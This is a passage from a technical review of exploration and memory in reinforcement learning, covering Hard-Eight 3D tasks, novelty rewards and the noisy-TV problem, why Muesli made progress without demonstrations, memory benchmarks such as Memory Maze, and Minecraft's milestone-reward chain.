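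Saade and colleagues report that RECODE beat the human average on six of the eight tasks, including Push Blocks for the first time. Their table shows it doing so on only five, with a Push Blocks score of 4.06 ± 2.14 against a human average of 8.40. The claim may refer to the best run or to a peak during training, but on average the agent collected the apple in roughly 40% of episodes.

All four agents' scores stayed at zero on Remember Sensor and Wall Sensor Stack. The lack of negative scores on Remember Sensor suggests that the agents never crossed the penalty sensors or had learned to avoid them. No novelty reward in either experiment produced a positive score on Remember Sensor.

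RECODE beats the human average on five of the eight tasks and BYOL-Explore on four, but their mean scores are practically the same, at about 69% for RECODE and 69.9% for BYOL-Explore. BYOL-Explore's mean comes from one agent for all eight tasks. When Saade and colleagues used RECODE with one-step features in a similar multi-task agent, it matched BYOL-Explore on all but one task.

### The noisy-TV problem

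Prediction error is a good sign of novelty only if the agent can eventually learn to predict what it sees. If a television in the room shows random pictures, the agent can never predict the next one, so it can stand in front of the screen and collect a novelty reward forever.

If the reward is the agent's surprise, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the outcome, then its average is

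H + D.

D measures how far the agent's predictions are from the true probabilities, and it falls to zero as the agent learns. H is the entropy of the outcome, the randomness that learning cannot reduce. For a screen that shows one of four equally likely pictures at each step, H is 2 bits per step. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows in a small example of this kind that an agent may keep a random display running even when it already knows the probabilities.

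A reward based on counts, by contrast, shrinks as pictures repeat. In the same example, the reward is 1/√(N + 1) for a picture that the agent has seen N times, so after 400 pictures, about 100 of each kind, it has fallen to about 0.1. This works only if the agent recognises a picture when it comes back. On a screen of random dots, no image repeats, so the count stays at zero unless the features used for counting leave out the dots.

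Hard-Eight contains no "noisy TV", meaning a source of endlessly unpredictable observations, and *BYOL-Explore* limits its claims to tasks whose dynamics are fairly deterministic. The colours and positions in each new room are random, but the agent's recurrent network can remember them once the agent has looked around, so they are mostly no longer surprising after the first look.

*Curiosity in Hindsight* tries to remove the part of the reward that comes from chance. Its example is a bet on a hidden dice roll. Someone who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can tell afterwards that the die must have shown another number. That fully explains the loss, so another bet would teach the player nothing about the rules.

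BYOL-Hindsight applies this idea to BYOL-Explore. After each step, a network that has seen the outcome produces a list of numbers z, which should contain whatever was unpredictable about it. Another network then reconstructs the outcome from the situation, the action and z. The reward is the error of this reconstruction plus a penalty term:

r = (1/λ) · ‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖² + log [p(z | x, a) / p(z)].

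Here x is the agent's summary of the situation, x′ is the features of the outcome, and λ is a constant that sets the balance. Without the penalty, z could be a copy of the outcome, which would make the reconstruction perfect everywhere and leave the agent with no novelty reward. The logarithm is large when z is predictable from the situation and the action, so training removes such information from z. The error then reflects what the agent could have learned to predict and excludes randomness.

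The main experiments used a small maze and Atari games. In the maze, the agent received only its novelty reward and had to get past four moving obstacles. BYOL-Explore, BYOL-Hindsight and RND all managed this when the obstacles moved predictably. When the obstacles moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got beyond the second.

In another version, the image filled with random dots whenever the agent chose to do nothing. BYOL-Explore then did nothing for the rest of the episode. RND also performed much worse. Its target is a fixed function of the image and so learnable in principle, but the dots vary too much for the network to learn it. BYOL-Hindsight explored as well as it had without the noise. It also matched BYOL-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge without sticky actions, so its protection against noise did little harm when there was no noise.

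Saade and colleagues tested RECODE and NGU on Montezuma's Revenge with a strip of random dots attached to the screen. NGU's score fell sharply, since the RND part of its reward works on the raw image. RECODE's average hardly changed, although its runs varied more. RECODE relies on its features to filter out this noise. It learns them by predicting the agent's actions, which do not affect the dots, so the features can leave the dots out.

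Saade and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring everything the agent cannot control suits video games but may not suit real environments. It also doesn't protect against noise that the agent can switch on, because the dots then help to identify the action. *Curiosity in Hindsight* notes that features of this kind can fail in that case.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration near such distractions as an open problem. Its method rewards learning progress, which is how much the agent's predictions improve, rather than prediction error. Random pictures produce large errors but no improvement, so the reward for watching them should disappear.

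### Newer methods and other tests

As of December 2026, RECODE still appears to hold the best published result on Hard-Eight, measured by the number of tasks on which an agent scores above the human average. Research on novelty rewards has continued, but mostly on other tests. *RLeXplore* (2024), a software library of such rewards, used Super Mario Bros., mazes, a simulated ant and Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) combined ICM, NGU and two other methods on 2D grid worlds and Procgen, a set of procedurally generated 2D games.

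*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares 24 kinds of novelty reward and related signals on simulated bodies and on Craftax, a 2D game modelled partly on Minecraft. *Temporal Representations For Exploration* rewards agents for reaching situations whose future is hard to predict, and tests them on walking, handling objects and moving through simulated rooms.

The computing required may be one reason few researchers use Hard-Eight. A single RECODE run on one task took 90 hours with 512 processors and five of Google's AI chips. Running each of the eight tasks three times, one run after another, would take 90 days on that hardware. An Atari run took 24 hours with an eighth as many processors.

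*Remember to be Curious* (2026) deals directly with forgetting in 3D. It trains a simulated drone to explore realistic scans of buildings. During training, the method builds a 3D reconstruction of everything the drone has seen in the episode and uses it to predict each new view. The drone earns a reward if the prediction is poor enough and gets a tiny penalty otherwise. Because the reconstruction lasts throughout the episode, a room the drone has already seen does not become new again.

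The agent also needs its own memory to find its way back to a door it has passed. Limiting the reconstruction to a short recent period made exploration clearly worse, and agents with more memory covered more of the building and went in circles less.

In buildings it had not encountered in training, the agent had seen 56.5% of the scene after 256 steps, compared with 52.7% for the best earlier method in the comparison, which also had a depth sensor. After 1,024 steps, the two were almost level at about 75%. After a little more training, the agent also learned to find apples for a sparse reward, and did better than agents that started from scratch. But the buildings never change, and the drone can only move forward, turn left or right, or pause. It has nothing to pick up or push, so its success is evidence of the kind of exploration that Navigate Cubes requires, which RND had already mastered,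 and not of the ability to use keys and tools.

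## Experiments with agents given neither demonstrations nor a novelty reward

If random exploration almost never reaches the apple, an agent with no demonstrations and no novelty reward should score close to zero on Hard-Eight. Most such agents did, but Muesli made progress on much of the suite, and no one has shown why.

### The agents that failed

R2D2, the version of R2D3 without demonstrations, already had the best results on a standard set of 57 Atari games and on DMLab-30, a set of thirty first-person tasks in DeepMind Lab, when Gulcehre and colleagues tested it on Hard-Eight. They trained it on one task at a time, for at least 10 billion steps each, and it never earned a positive reward.

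Randomised prior functions, the later form of Osband's deep exploration, did not help R2D2 either. They combine the agent's value estimates with the output of a fixed random network, which gives the agent arbitrary but consistent preferences in unfamiliar situations. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried IMPALA, an agent that adjusts its policy directly instead of deriving it from value estimates. They gave it an extra reward for pixel control (changing what appears in the image), so it had slightly more help than R2D2. It failed on every task they tried, though they do not say how many.

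*BYOL-Explore* also tested an agent that used the same learning algorithm, V-MPO, but received only the task reward. Its mean clipped human-normalised score was 7.1%. About 6.3 percentage points of this came from Navigate Cubes, where it averaged 3.95 against a human average of 7.80. It averaged 0.30 on Push Blocks, equivalent to an apple in 3% of episodes, and no more than 0.02 on any other task. These are its highest averages at any point in training, so its typical performance was probably worse. On ten Atari games known for hard exploration, a plain V-MPO agent reached 63.4%.

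This pattern fits the argument about subgoals, because Navigate Cubes is the one task without a key, a sensor or a tool. But R2D2 never reached the apple even on this task. Saade and colleagues report that the BYOL-Explore results took 10 billion frames of training. If the plain agent trained for as long, it saw about 1.25 billion frames of Navigate Cubes, while R2D2 saw at least 20 billion. Something other than the amount of experience must explain the difference between their results.

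*Representations and Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Singular Value Decomposition* (2023) reports another test of plain V-MPO on all eight tasks at once. In three runs, the agent solved none of them.

### Muesli's progress

Avila Pires, Behbahani and colleagues (2023) reported a contrary result in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments*. They trained a plain Muesli agent on the whole suite as a baseline for their own agent, H2O2, and ran each agent five times. Their agents made progress on six of the eight tasks. The exceptions were Throw Across and Remember Sensor, the same two tasks that R2D3 failed to learn from its first 100 demonstrations.

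Agents that made progress on a task did not necessarily master it, and the results appear as learning curves, without a table of final scores. H2O2 did better than the standard Muesli agent on Baseball and Wall Sensor Stack, so the standard agent may have learned less on those two tasks. However, a plain Muesli agent with a wider network beat H2O2 on Baseball. At least one agent given neither demonstrations nor a novelty reward therefore learned to complete all seven subgoals in some of its episodes.

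Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, describe how the algorithm works. A policy network gives each action a probability, and the agent draws its next action from those probabilities. A second network, the model, predicts what would follow each action. From it the agent estimates the advantage A(s, a), which is how much better action a is than the policy's average in situation s. It then calculates a target policy:

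π′(a | s) = π(a | s) · exp(clip(A(s, a), −1, 1)) / z(s).

Here π is an earlier version of the policy, and z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Clipping keeps the advantage between −1 and 1, so the exponential multiplies or divides an action's weight by at most 2.7. Hessel and colleagues prove that the target can move at most tanh(1/2), or about 46%, of the probability from some actions to others. Training pulls the policy towards this target and also directly favours actions with a positive advantage.

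This formula includes no reward for novelty. Before the first reward, every true advantage is zero, so the target would equal the earlier policy if the agent's estimates were exact.

Avila Pires and colleagues mention no demonstrations, novelty reward or milestone rewards in their description of the plain agent. They list its discount factor (0.997), action repeat (4), learning rate and similar settings, and refer to Hessel and colleagues for the rest. Half of each training batch came from stored experience. Judging by that description, the agent explored only by sampling actions from its own policy.

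### H2O2 and the cost of more choices

H2O2 (Hierarchical Hybrid Offline-Online) has two controllers. At each decision, the upper controller either picks an ordinary action or sets a goal, which is a list of 32 numbers representing an image the agent might see. If it sets a goal, the lower controller acts until it estimates that it has reached the goal or until seven steps have passed. This stretch of behaviour is called an option.

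The lower controller learns from the agent's own recordings. The method picks two moments in a recording, treats the later image as a goal and gives a reward of 1 for reaching it. This works with any recording, even one without an apple, so in principle the agent could learn to walk up to a key before it had ever opened a door. The method also gives priority to stretches that contain a task reward, but this has no effect until the agent has earned one.

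H2O2's controller could count as help with exploration, but it cannot explain the progress on the suite, because the plain Muesli agent had an average score close to H2O2's without one.

Avila Pires and colleagues found that longer or more varied options could hurt performance, even though they let the agent do more with each decision.

| What they varied | Values tried | Best result |
|---|---|---|
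| Longest option, in steps | 7, 16, 32 | 7 |
| Numbers describing a goal | 16, 32, 48 | 32 |
| Compression of the goals | Five levels, from almost none to the maximum | The higher levels, including the maximum |
| Discount factor | 0.9, 0.99, 0.997 | 0.997 |

With a limit of 32 steps, the agent spent about half of its first 2 billion frames requesting goals that the lower controller judged unreachable, and each request wasted a step. A lower discount factor made the agent use options more often, but its scores fell. Avila Pires and colleagues suggest that the change made the agent weight immediate reward too heavily and explore less well.

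They explain the other results by arguing that a larger set of options gives the upper controller a harder problem. An untrained agent does not know which options are useful, so it has to search through the useless ones too. The choice of actions can therefore make a task harder to explore even when the room stays the same.

### Continuous actions and action repeat

R2D2 and Muesli differed in almost everything, including their actions, action repeat, training tasks and learning algorithm. The V-MPO agents shared some of Muesli's settings and still failed, which helps narrow the explanations.

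R2D2 chose one of 46 actions at each decision. The Muesli agent had eight continuous controls and two on-off switches, which would let it walk, turn and grip in any combination. The V-MPO agent in *BYOL-Explore* also had continuous controls, but it learned none of the tasks that need a key. Continuous control alone is therefore not enough to learn those tasks, though it may be why V-MPO sometimes crossed the room in Navigate Cubes and R2D2 did not.

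Separate controls may not make lucky accidents more common. If one of the switches closes the hand and an untrained agent sets it at random, the agent would keep hold of a key for 40 frames about once in 1,000 attempts, at an action repeat of 4. An agent choosing at random from the list of 46 actions would do so about once in 200. But if the probability of gripping drifted up to 80%, the agent with the switch would succeed about once in nine attempts, however it moved. The agent with the list would have to shift probability away from 19 actions to achieve the same.

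The action repeat matters at least as much, because R2D2's setting of 2 requires twice as many decisions as Muesli's setting of 4 for the same carry. But a higher repeat helps only up to a point. Avila Pires and colleagues also trained plain Muesli agents with action repeats of 8 and 12, and both did significantly worse than the agent with 4. At 12, each action lasts about 0.4 seconds at the simulation's default speed, which is probably too coarse for handling objects. A comparison between 4 and 2 is missing, and it would show whether R2D2's setting could have held Muesli back. Gulcehre and colleagues did try 4 with R2D3, but that agent had demonstrations.

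### Skills carried over between tasks

R2D2 learned each task separately, from scratch, while the Muesli agent trained on all eight together. An agent that finds the apple in Navigate Cubes could learn to approach large apples wherever it sees them. It could also learn to touch keys to sensors in Drawbridge, because small apples reward some of the crossings. Both skills would make it more likely to succeed in Wall Sensor, which contains most of the later steps of Baseball. Since the chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of completing each step, modest gains at several subgoals could be enough for the agent to succeed.

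The plain V-MPO agents also trained on all eight tasks, but this did not start this chain for them. The agent that made progress on Navigate Cubes scored only 0.02 on Wall Sensor.

The only direct comparison is for BYOL-Explore's agent with a novelty reward, which did slightly better when trained on single tasks than on all eight together. This is only weak evidence against carry-over between tasks, because total experience was held equal. The joint agent had one-eighth as much practice on each task and still came close, so some skills may have carried over and made up for part of the lost practice. A novelty reward also gives an agent another way to discover what keys do, so it has less need of skills from other tasks.

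### The learning algorithm

An agent may reach the apple by accident and then fail to learn from it. V-MPO learns only from recent experience, so a single lucky episode affects only a few updates. Muesli can train on that episode again later, because half of its training data is stored experience. In two DeepMind Lab mazes, Avila Pires and colleagues found that the share of stored data affected how quickly Muesli learned, and a share of 90% let it match two other leading agents early in training.

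Storage cannot explain why Muesli did better than R2D2, however. R2D2 also learned from stored experience, but it had no success to replay.

How the network learns to describe what it sees may matter as well. *Representations and Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Singular Value Decomposition* adds a training objective to V-MPO that involves no novelty reward. One network turns the history so far into a list of features, and another does the same for what happens next. Let Σᵢⱼ be the average product of feature i of the history and feature j of the future. Training minimises

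L = −mean(Σᵢᵢ) + λ · mean(Σᵢⱼ² for i ≠ j),

where λ is a constant. The first term makes matching features agree, so the history features have to carry information about the future. The second keeps the features from duplicating one another.

V-MPO solved nearly two tasks with this objective alone, up from none. It solved one with an older objective of a similar kind, the same number as with an RND novelty reward. Also using the new features to create a novelty reward raised the number to nearly four.

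The paper attributes plain V-MPO's failure to its lack of any mechanism to encourage exploration. But nearly two tasks were solved without such a mechanism, which suggests that this is only part of the reason. Either plain V-MPO sometimes reached the apple but could not learn from it, or better features changed how the agent moved around. The exact numbers are uncertain because each agent had only three runs, and each run tended to either solve a task or fail completely.

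Muesli's model could improve its features in a similar way, and Hessel and colleagues list this among the benefits of learning a model. But the model predicts rewards, values and the policy's own choices instead of images, so it has little to learn until the agent gets its first apple. It should therefore help mainly with tasks where the agent already succeeds occasionally.

Network size also affected performance. Avila Pires and colleagues tested the plain Muesli learning algorithm on the same tasks with three networks larger than the standard one, which had 32 million parameters. The agent with 68 million parameters did as well or better on every task where the agents made progress. The agent with 48 million, whose network was both deeper and wider than the standard one, did worse than any other agent in the comparison.

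The discount factor is a weaker candidate. V-MPO used 0.99 in the BYOL-Explore experiments, while Muesli used 0.997, and H2O2 did worse at 0.99. But the agent with BYOL-Explore's novelty reward also used 0.99 and still learned several tasks.

### Changes to the environment

The tasks may also have become easier between 2019 and 2023. The only documented change fixed the bug in Wall Sensor Stack, removing a shortcut from that one task.

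Other results from the same period make a general change unlikely. Saade and colleagues tested an NGU agent with one-step features, which should also have done better on a much easier suite, but it scored zero on all but one task. Avila Pires also co-wrote *BYOL-Explore*, in which plain V-MPO failed a year earlier, so the two teams probably had access to the same version. An undocumented change is still possible.

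### Whose probability it is

No published experiment appears to isolate the cause. One could train a plain Muesli agent on Wall Sensor alone, with R2D2's 46 actions and an action repeat of 2, and then restore one difference at a time. If the agent succeeded only when it also trained on the other seven tasks, for example, that would be good evidence that learning carries over from those tasks.

Whatever the cause, the probability of completing a subgoal by chance depends on the room, what a random action does, how long it lasts and what the agent has already learned, perhaps in another room. R2D2's score of zero on Hard-Eight shows that one kind of random exploration fails there with one set of controls. Other agents without demonstrations or a novelty reward can be much more likely to complete a subgoal by chance in the same rooms.

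The Muesli agent beat R2D2 without a novelty reward, so a score above R2D2's is weak evidence that such a reward works. A better test compares the same agent with and without the reward. *BYOL-Explore* did this with V-MPO, and the reward raised the mean clipped score from 7.1% to 69.9%.

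## What the tasks show about memory

No published agent has reliably learned Remember Sensor, which requires the agent to bring a block back down a long hallway to a sensor of the same colour. These failures could have causes other than poor memory, because even an agent with a perfect memory might never reach the apple or never learn that the colour matters.

### Remember Sensor across agents

| Agent | Help with exploration | Result |
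|---|---|---|
| R2D3 | Demonstrations | Not learned; some negative scores |
| R2D3 with a higher action repeat and stored memory | Demonstrations | Fetches a random block; occasionally succeeds |
| V-MPO | None | −0.29 |
| BYOL-Explore, RND and ICM | Novelty reward | 0.00 |
| NGU and RECODE, each with two kinds of features | Novelty reward | 0.00 |
| Muesli and H2O2 | No demonstrations or novelty reward | No progress |

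The figures for V-MPO, BYOL-Explore, RND and ICM are their highest average scores during training. V-MPO's average was negative even at its best, so in at least one of its three runs the agent must have kept crossing the penalty sensors outside the block room. The other three agents peaked at zero, but they may have had negative scores at other times in training.

People find the task long but not especially hard. Gulcehre and colleagues report an average human score of 7.7 with a standard deviation of only 1.4, compared with 4.1 in Baseball. If the apple is worth 10 points, more than about three failures in the 100 demonstrations would have pushed the standard deviation above 1.4. So nearly all the demonstrations must have succeeded, and most of the 2.3 points missing from the average must be penalties. This rules out the problem R2D3 had with Throw Across, where almost half the demonstrations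 contained no apple.

In a follow-up experiment, Gulcehre and colleagues raised the action repeat and changed how the learner handled memory. R2D3 then learned to fetch a block and bring it back to the hallway, but it picked the block at random and only occasionally got the apple. It could explore well enough to complete the route, but either it no longer remembered the colour when it chose a block, or it had not learned to use the colour to choose.

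### How much of an episode the learner sees

R2D3's learner trains on recorded sequences of 80 decisions, and in the main experiments its memory was empty at the start of each sequence. At an action repeat of 2 and the simulation's default speed, 80 decisions last just over five seconds. The average human attempt at Remember Sensor takes 853 frames, about 427 decisions or 28 seconds. An attempt of that length yields about ten overlapping sequences, and the sensor is likely to appear only in those near the beginning and end of the attempt.

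Suppose a person picks up the block halfway through the episode, about 200 decisions after leaving the sensor. A training sequence from the block room then doesn't include the sensor's colour. Red blocks led to the apple in some recordings and blue blocks in others, so the learner can only give them similar values. Sequences from the end of the episode show the block and the sensor together, and the learner could discover from these that a match leads to the apple, but by then the agent has already chosen its block.

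In the follow-up, the learner began each sequence with the memory the agent had at that point in the original episode. This memory could include the colour only if the network had already learned to keep it. Training corrects the network only within each sequence, so it does not directly teach the network to save a colour for use 200 decisions later. The stored memory also comes from an older version of the network, so the current version may process it incorrectly.

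The higher action repeat helps by making each sequence cover more time. With an action repeat of 4, a sequence of 80 decisions spans more than a third of the average human attempt, up from less than a fifth. Gulcehre and colleagues made both changes at once, so their result does not show which one helped.

### Whether the trip is worth the penalty

At the start of an average human attempt, the apple is worth 28% of its full value under R2D3's discount factor of 0.997, but only 1.4% under BYOL-Explore's 0.99. Discounting reduces the value of the penalties less because they come earlier in the episode.

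Suppose an agent moves at human speed, succeeds with probability p, and incurs all 2.3 points of penalties halfway through an episode of T decisions. Making the trip is better than staying near the sensor if

10 · p · γᵀ > 2.3 · γ^(T/2),

or p > 0.23 / γ^(T/2).

| Discount factor | Action repeat | Value of the apple at the start | Success rate that makes the trip worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.997 | 2 | 2.8 | 44% |
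| 0.997 | 4 | 5.3 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.14 | None is high enough |
| 0.99 | 4 | 1.2 | 67% |

With four equally common colours, an agent that picks a block at random succeeds 25% of the time, so in all four cases it would do better to stay put. An agent that forgets the colour may therefore learn to avoid the hallway and score zero, the same as an agent that never found the block room. At a discount factor of 0.99 and an action repeat of 2, even an agent that always picked the right block would have no reason to enter the hallway.

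These figures are rough. A faster agent could manage with a lower success rate, and a novelty reward could outweigh the penalties for a while. R2D3 also clipped positive and negative rewards differently, which changes the balance between them. Not every agent learns to avoid the hallway, either. V-MPO also used 0.99 and kept incurring penalties.

### Learning that the colour matters

Push Blocks also requires the agent to match a colour, but its sensor and blocks are in the same room. The agent can look at the sensor again shortly before it pushes a block, so it needs much less memory.

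R2D3 was still slow to learn the rule. Gulcehre and colleagues recorded how often it pushed a block into the recess during its first 12 billion steps, and compared how often that block had the right colour with the rate expected from random choice. By then the agent had some success at pushing blocks in, but it had not mastered the colour rule. It began to earn rewards regularly only after about 20 billion steps.

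R2D3 may therefore have chosen randomly in Remember Sensor because it had not yet learned that the colour mattered, as happened in Push Blocks, rather than because it forgot the colour. R2D3 would have failed Push Blocks too if training had stopped at 10 billion steps, the minimum in the main experiments.

The comparison is limited because a wrong choice is final in Push Blocks, which may slow learning, and because some of the colour-matching figures rest on as few as five pushes in 200 episodes. Counting colour matches would still be useful for Remember Sensor, because it gives more information than the score does. For example, if an agent fetched 20 blocks and ten matched, an agent choosing randomly among four colours would get at least that many matches only about 1.4% of the time.

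### Controls that would separate the causes

None of the four studies behind the results above reports a version of Remember Sensor that separates memory from exploration. Several such versions are possible, and some don't require access to the simulation.

One way to test whether the agent fails because it forgets the colour is to keep the colour visible. A researcher could read it from the first few images and draw it as a border around all later ones. If the agent then learned the task, it could evidently handle the route and the blocks. If it still fetched random blocks, forgetting could not be the whole problem. But a visible colour also makes the rule easier to learn, because every training sequence now contains it, so a success would not prove that the original agent forgot.

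A probe could help settle that. This is a separate network that predicts the sensor's colour from the agent's internal state as the agent enters the block room. If the probe predicts the colour correctly while the agent still chooses at random, the agent has the information but doesn't use it.

Starting the agent near the block room, just after it has glimpsed the sensor, would remove most of the exploration. It would also shorten how long the agent must remember the colour, so either change could explain a success. Holding the agent still for the time saved would keep the demand on memory the same, but this requires control over the simulation.

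A milestone reward for reaching the block room would make exploration easier without shortening the wait. The penalty sensors already detect when the agent arrives, so an outside researcher could turn the first penalty of each episode into a bonus. If the agent then reached the block room in every episode but chose blocks at random, poor exploration would no longer plausibly explain its failures.

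### DeepMind's Memory Tasks Suite

Some benchmarks have controls of this kind built in. DeepMind's Memory Tasks Suite, released in 2019 and described by Fortunato, Tan and colleagues, contains 13 first-person tasks in four families.

Spot the Difference is the task family closest to Remember Sensor. The agent looks at blocks in one room, passes through a corridor that holds it for a set number of frames, and then enters a second room, where it has to find the block that has changed colour. In the passive version, the first room's blocks stand beside the corridor entrance, so the agent always sees them. An agent that does well only in this version probably fails to look at the blocks in the basic version.

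The other families test different kinds of memory:

- PsychLab imitates a psychology laboratory. In one task the agent has to say whether it has seen an image before, and in another it compares two patterns separated by a delay.
- In Goal Navigation, the agent has to find its way back to a goal after the environment moves it to a random place. One pair of tasks uses the same kind of arena with a visible and an invisible goal.
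- In Transitive Inference, the agent learns the order of neighbouring pairs in a chain of objects, such as A below B and B below C. It then has to choose between two objects, such as B and D, that it has not seen together.

Nearly every task also has held-out levels that the agent does not see in training. Some change the stimuli, such as by using new colours, and others change the scale, with a longer delay or more objects. An agent that copes with new colours but not with longer delays has learned a general rule but cannot apply it over a longer wait. The reverse result would suggest that the agent remembers well but has tied the rule to particular colours.

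*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) criticises the suite on two grounds. In some tasks the agent starts far from the goal, so a low score may reflect poor exploration rather than poor memory. The tasks also tend to require the agent to remember little information, such as one left-or-right choice or one location. The second criticism also applies to Remember Sensor, which tests how long an agent can remember but hardly tests how much, because one of four colours is only two bits of information.

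### Memory Maze

Pasukonis and colleagues designed Memory Maze to demand more memory and less exploration. Each episode takes place in a new random maze with three to six coloured objects. The border of the image shows the colour of the object the agent must find. Touching that object earns 1 point and changes the target, while touching any other object has no effect. The maze and the objects stay in place throughout the episode, so an agent that remembers them can take the shortest route to each new target it has already seen.

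An agent without memory still finds some targets by chance, especially when it starts close to one. An agent can therefore learn early on to approach the right colour, then improve by remembering more. The table compares some of the agents with a person and with an oracle, which knows the whole maze from the start.

| | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
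| Oracle | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA, 100 million steps | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer, 100 million steps | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer with carried-over memory | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| The same, also trained to predict object positions | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |
| R2I, 400 million steps | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| R2I with learning during the test | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |

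The human scores come from one experienced player, who played ten episodes of each size. The player collected rewards slowly at first and faster later, which is good evidence that memory helps.

Dreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains on its predictions. The standard version began every 48-step training sequence with an empty memory, much as R2D3 did with its 80-step sequences. Carrying memory over between sequences raised the average score on all four sizes. This supports the idea that R2D3's training limited what it could learn to remember. However, Gulcehre and colleagues found no general benefit from storing memories over starting empty and filling the memory during the first 40 decisions.

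Pasukonis and colleagues then gave Dreamer an extra training task, predicting where the objects were. Its score on the 13×13 maze rose from 21.4 to 37.3, and they concluded that memory was the bottleneck. But the extra task may also have improved Dreamer's perception. On the largest maze, Dreamer still scored below IMPALA even with the extra task, so poor memory for object positions was probably not its only weakness.

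They also tested memory directly, with probes on networks trained only on recorded episodes. In the 9×9 maze, a probe could read 94% of the wall layout from the memory of Dreamer's world model, compared with 84% from the current image alone. In the 15×15 maze, the figures were 80.5% and 78.7%, so the model remembered very little of the layout. The same method would work for the colour in Remember Sensor.

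In *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024), R2I, a version of Dreamer with a network better suited to long sequences, beat the human player on the three smaller mazes. The figures in the table come from *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026), which also let R2I keep learning during each test episode. Half of the training data for this learning comes from the current maze and half from earlier training, so the agent can store the maze in its network's weights as well as in its recurrent memory. Learning during the test raised R2I's score on the largest maze from 42.0 to 54.1, the best published result but below the human score of 67.7.

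Burchi and colleagues checked that the improvement came from information about the current maze. In a simpler 2D version of the largest maze, R2I scored 171.6 without extra learning, 171.7 when it learned only from old data, and 244.3 when it also learned from the current episode. The method is slow, taking about 39 minutes per episode of the largest 3D maze.

Even in Memory Maze, a low score may reflect too little training. On the largest maze, R2I scored 20.3 after 100 million steps and 42.0 after 400 million, with no change to its memory. The benchmark also provides little evidence about whether an agent can learn what to remember when it almost never gets a reward, which is the particular difficulty of Remember Sensor.

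### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer memory benchmarks mostly avoid that combination too. On the tasks in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, agents with memory did better than agents without it, but worse than agents that received extra information about the true state. The suite leaves out one maze because it also posed a hard exploration problem with a sparse reward. To learn effectively, agents needed 256 parallel copies of the environment in one easier maze and 512 in another.

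Other benchmarks divide memory into separate abilities. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) introduces MIKASA-Robo, a set of 32 robot manipulation tasks in 12 categories. It argues that an agent may remember an object's properties for a long time but still struggle to recall a sequence, and that a narrow set of tests would miss this weakness.

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* tests whether agents can replace a memory when it goes out of date. Remember Sensor does not require this, because the sensor's colour stays the same throughout an episode. It is more like ViZDoom-Two-Colors, an earlier 3D navigation task in which the right decision depends on a colour the agent saw before.

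*Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, covers newer tests in simulated buildings. In FindingDory, an agent has to use what it saw earlier to decide where to go. 3DMem-Bench combines questions about past events with tasks in changing, multi-room environments. The survey finds that few current benchmarks systematically trace a failure to a particular stage of memory.

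*MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language-model agents doing work such as coding and web navigation, reports memory scores separately from reasoning, retrieval and tool use. A comparable score for a 3D task like Remember Sensor would also have to separate memory from the agent's ability to find the block room and carry a block back.

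## Minecraft and other 3D tasks with a different reward design

Getting a diamond in the video game Minecraft takes a longer chain of subgoals than any Hard-Eight task, and experienced players need about 20 minutes to do it. Several agents have still managed it, one of them without human data or a novelty reward. The main difference is that researchers usually reward a Minecraft agent for each new item on the way to the diamond, whereas Hard-Eight tasks mostly reward the agent only for the final apple.

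### Twelve items

A Minecraft player starts with nothing in a randomly generated 3D world of blocks and must gather materials to make tools. Each new pickaxe can break a harder material, which the player needs for the next step. In *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019) proposed a contest to obtain a diamond, and wrote that an agent exploring at random has practically no chance of succeeding. Diamonds are also hard to find, and iron is 20 times as common.

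The table shows the chain with the rewards that *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) lists for the 2021 contest. An agent can earn each reward only once per episode.

| Item | What the player needs for it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Bare hands and a tree | 1 |
| Planks | Logs | 2 |
| Stick | Planks | 4 |
| Crafting table | Planks | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Planks, sticks, crafting table | 8 |
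| Stone | Wooden pickaxe | 16 |
| Furnace | Stone, crafting table | 32 |
| Stone pickaxe | Stone, sticks, crafting table | 32 |
| Iron ore | Stone pickaxe | 64 |
| Iron ingot | Iron ore, furnace, fuel | 128 |
| Iron pickaxe | Iron ingots, sticks, crafting table | 256 |
| Diamond | Iron pickaxe | 1,024 |

An agent that collects every item up to and including the iron pickaxe earns 547 points, and the diamond brings the total to 1,571. The organisers chose this steep increase to favour agents that get far over agents that reliably collect the early items. The increase also makes average scores hard to interpret. An agent that collected every item in 5% of its episodes and nothing in the rest would average 79 points, more than an agent that collected the first seven items every time.

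In the MineRL contests, the agent also sees a list of the items it is carrying. The list shows much of the agent's progress along the chain, so the agent has less to remember than one in Hard-Eight, where the observations include only whether the hand holds something.

### Sixty decisions for the first log

Milestone rewards shorten the search because the agent can master one subgoal at a time. They help only if the agent sometimes reaches the first subgoal by chance, which it almost never does with Minecraft's ordinary controls.

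Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, point out that an agent already facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 decisions in a row to get one log. If it presses the button at random half the time, its chance of doing so is

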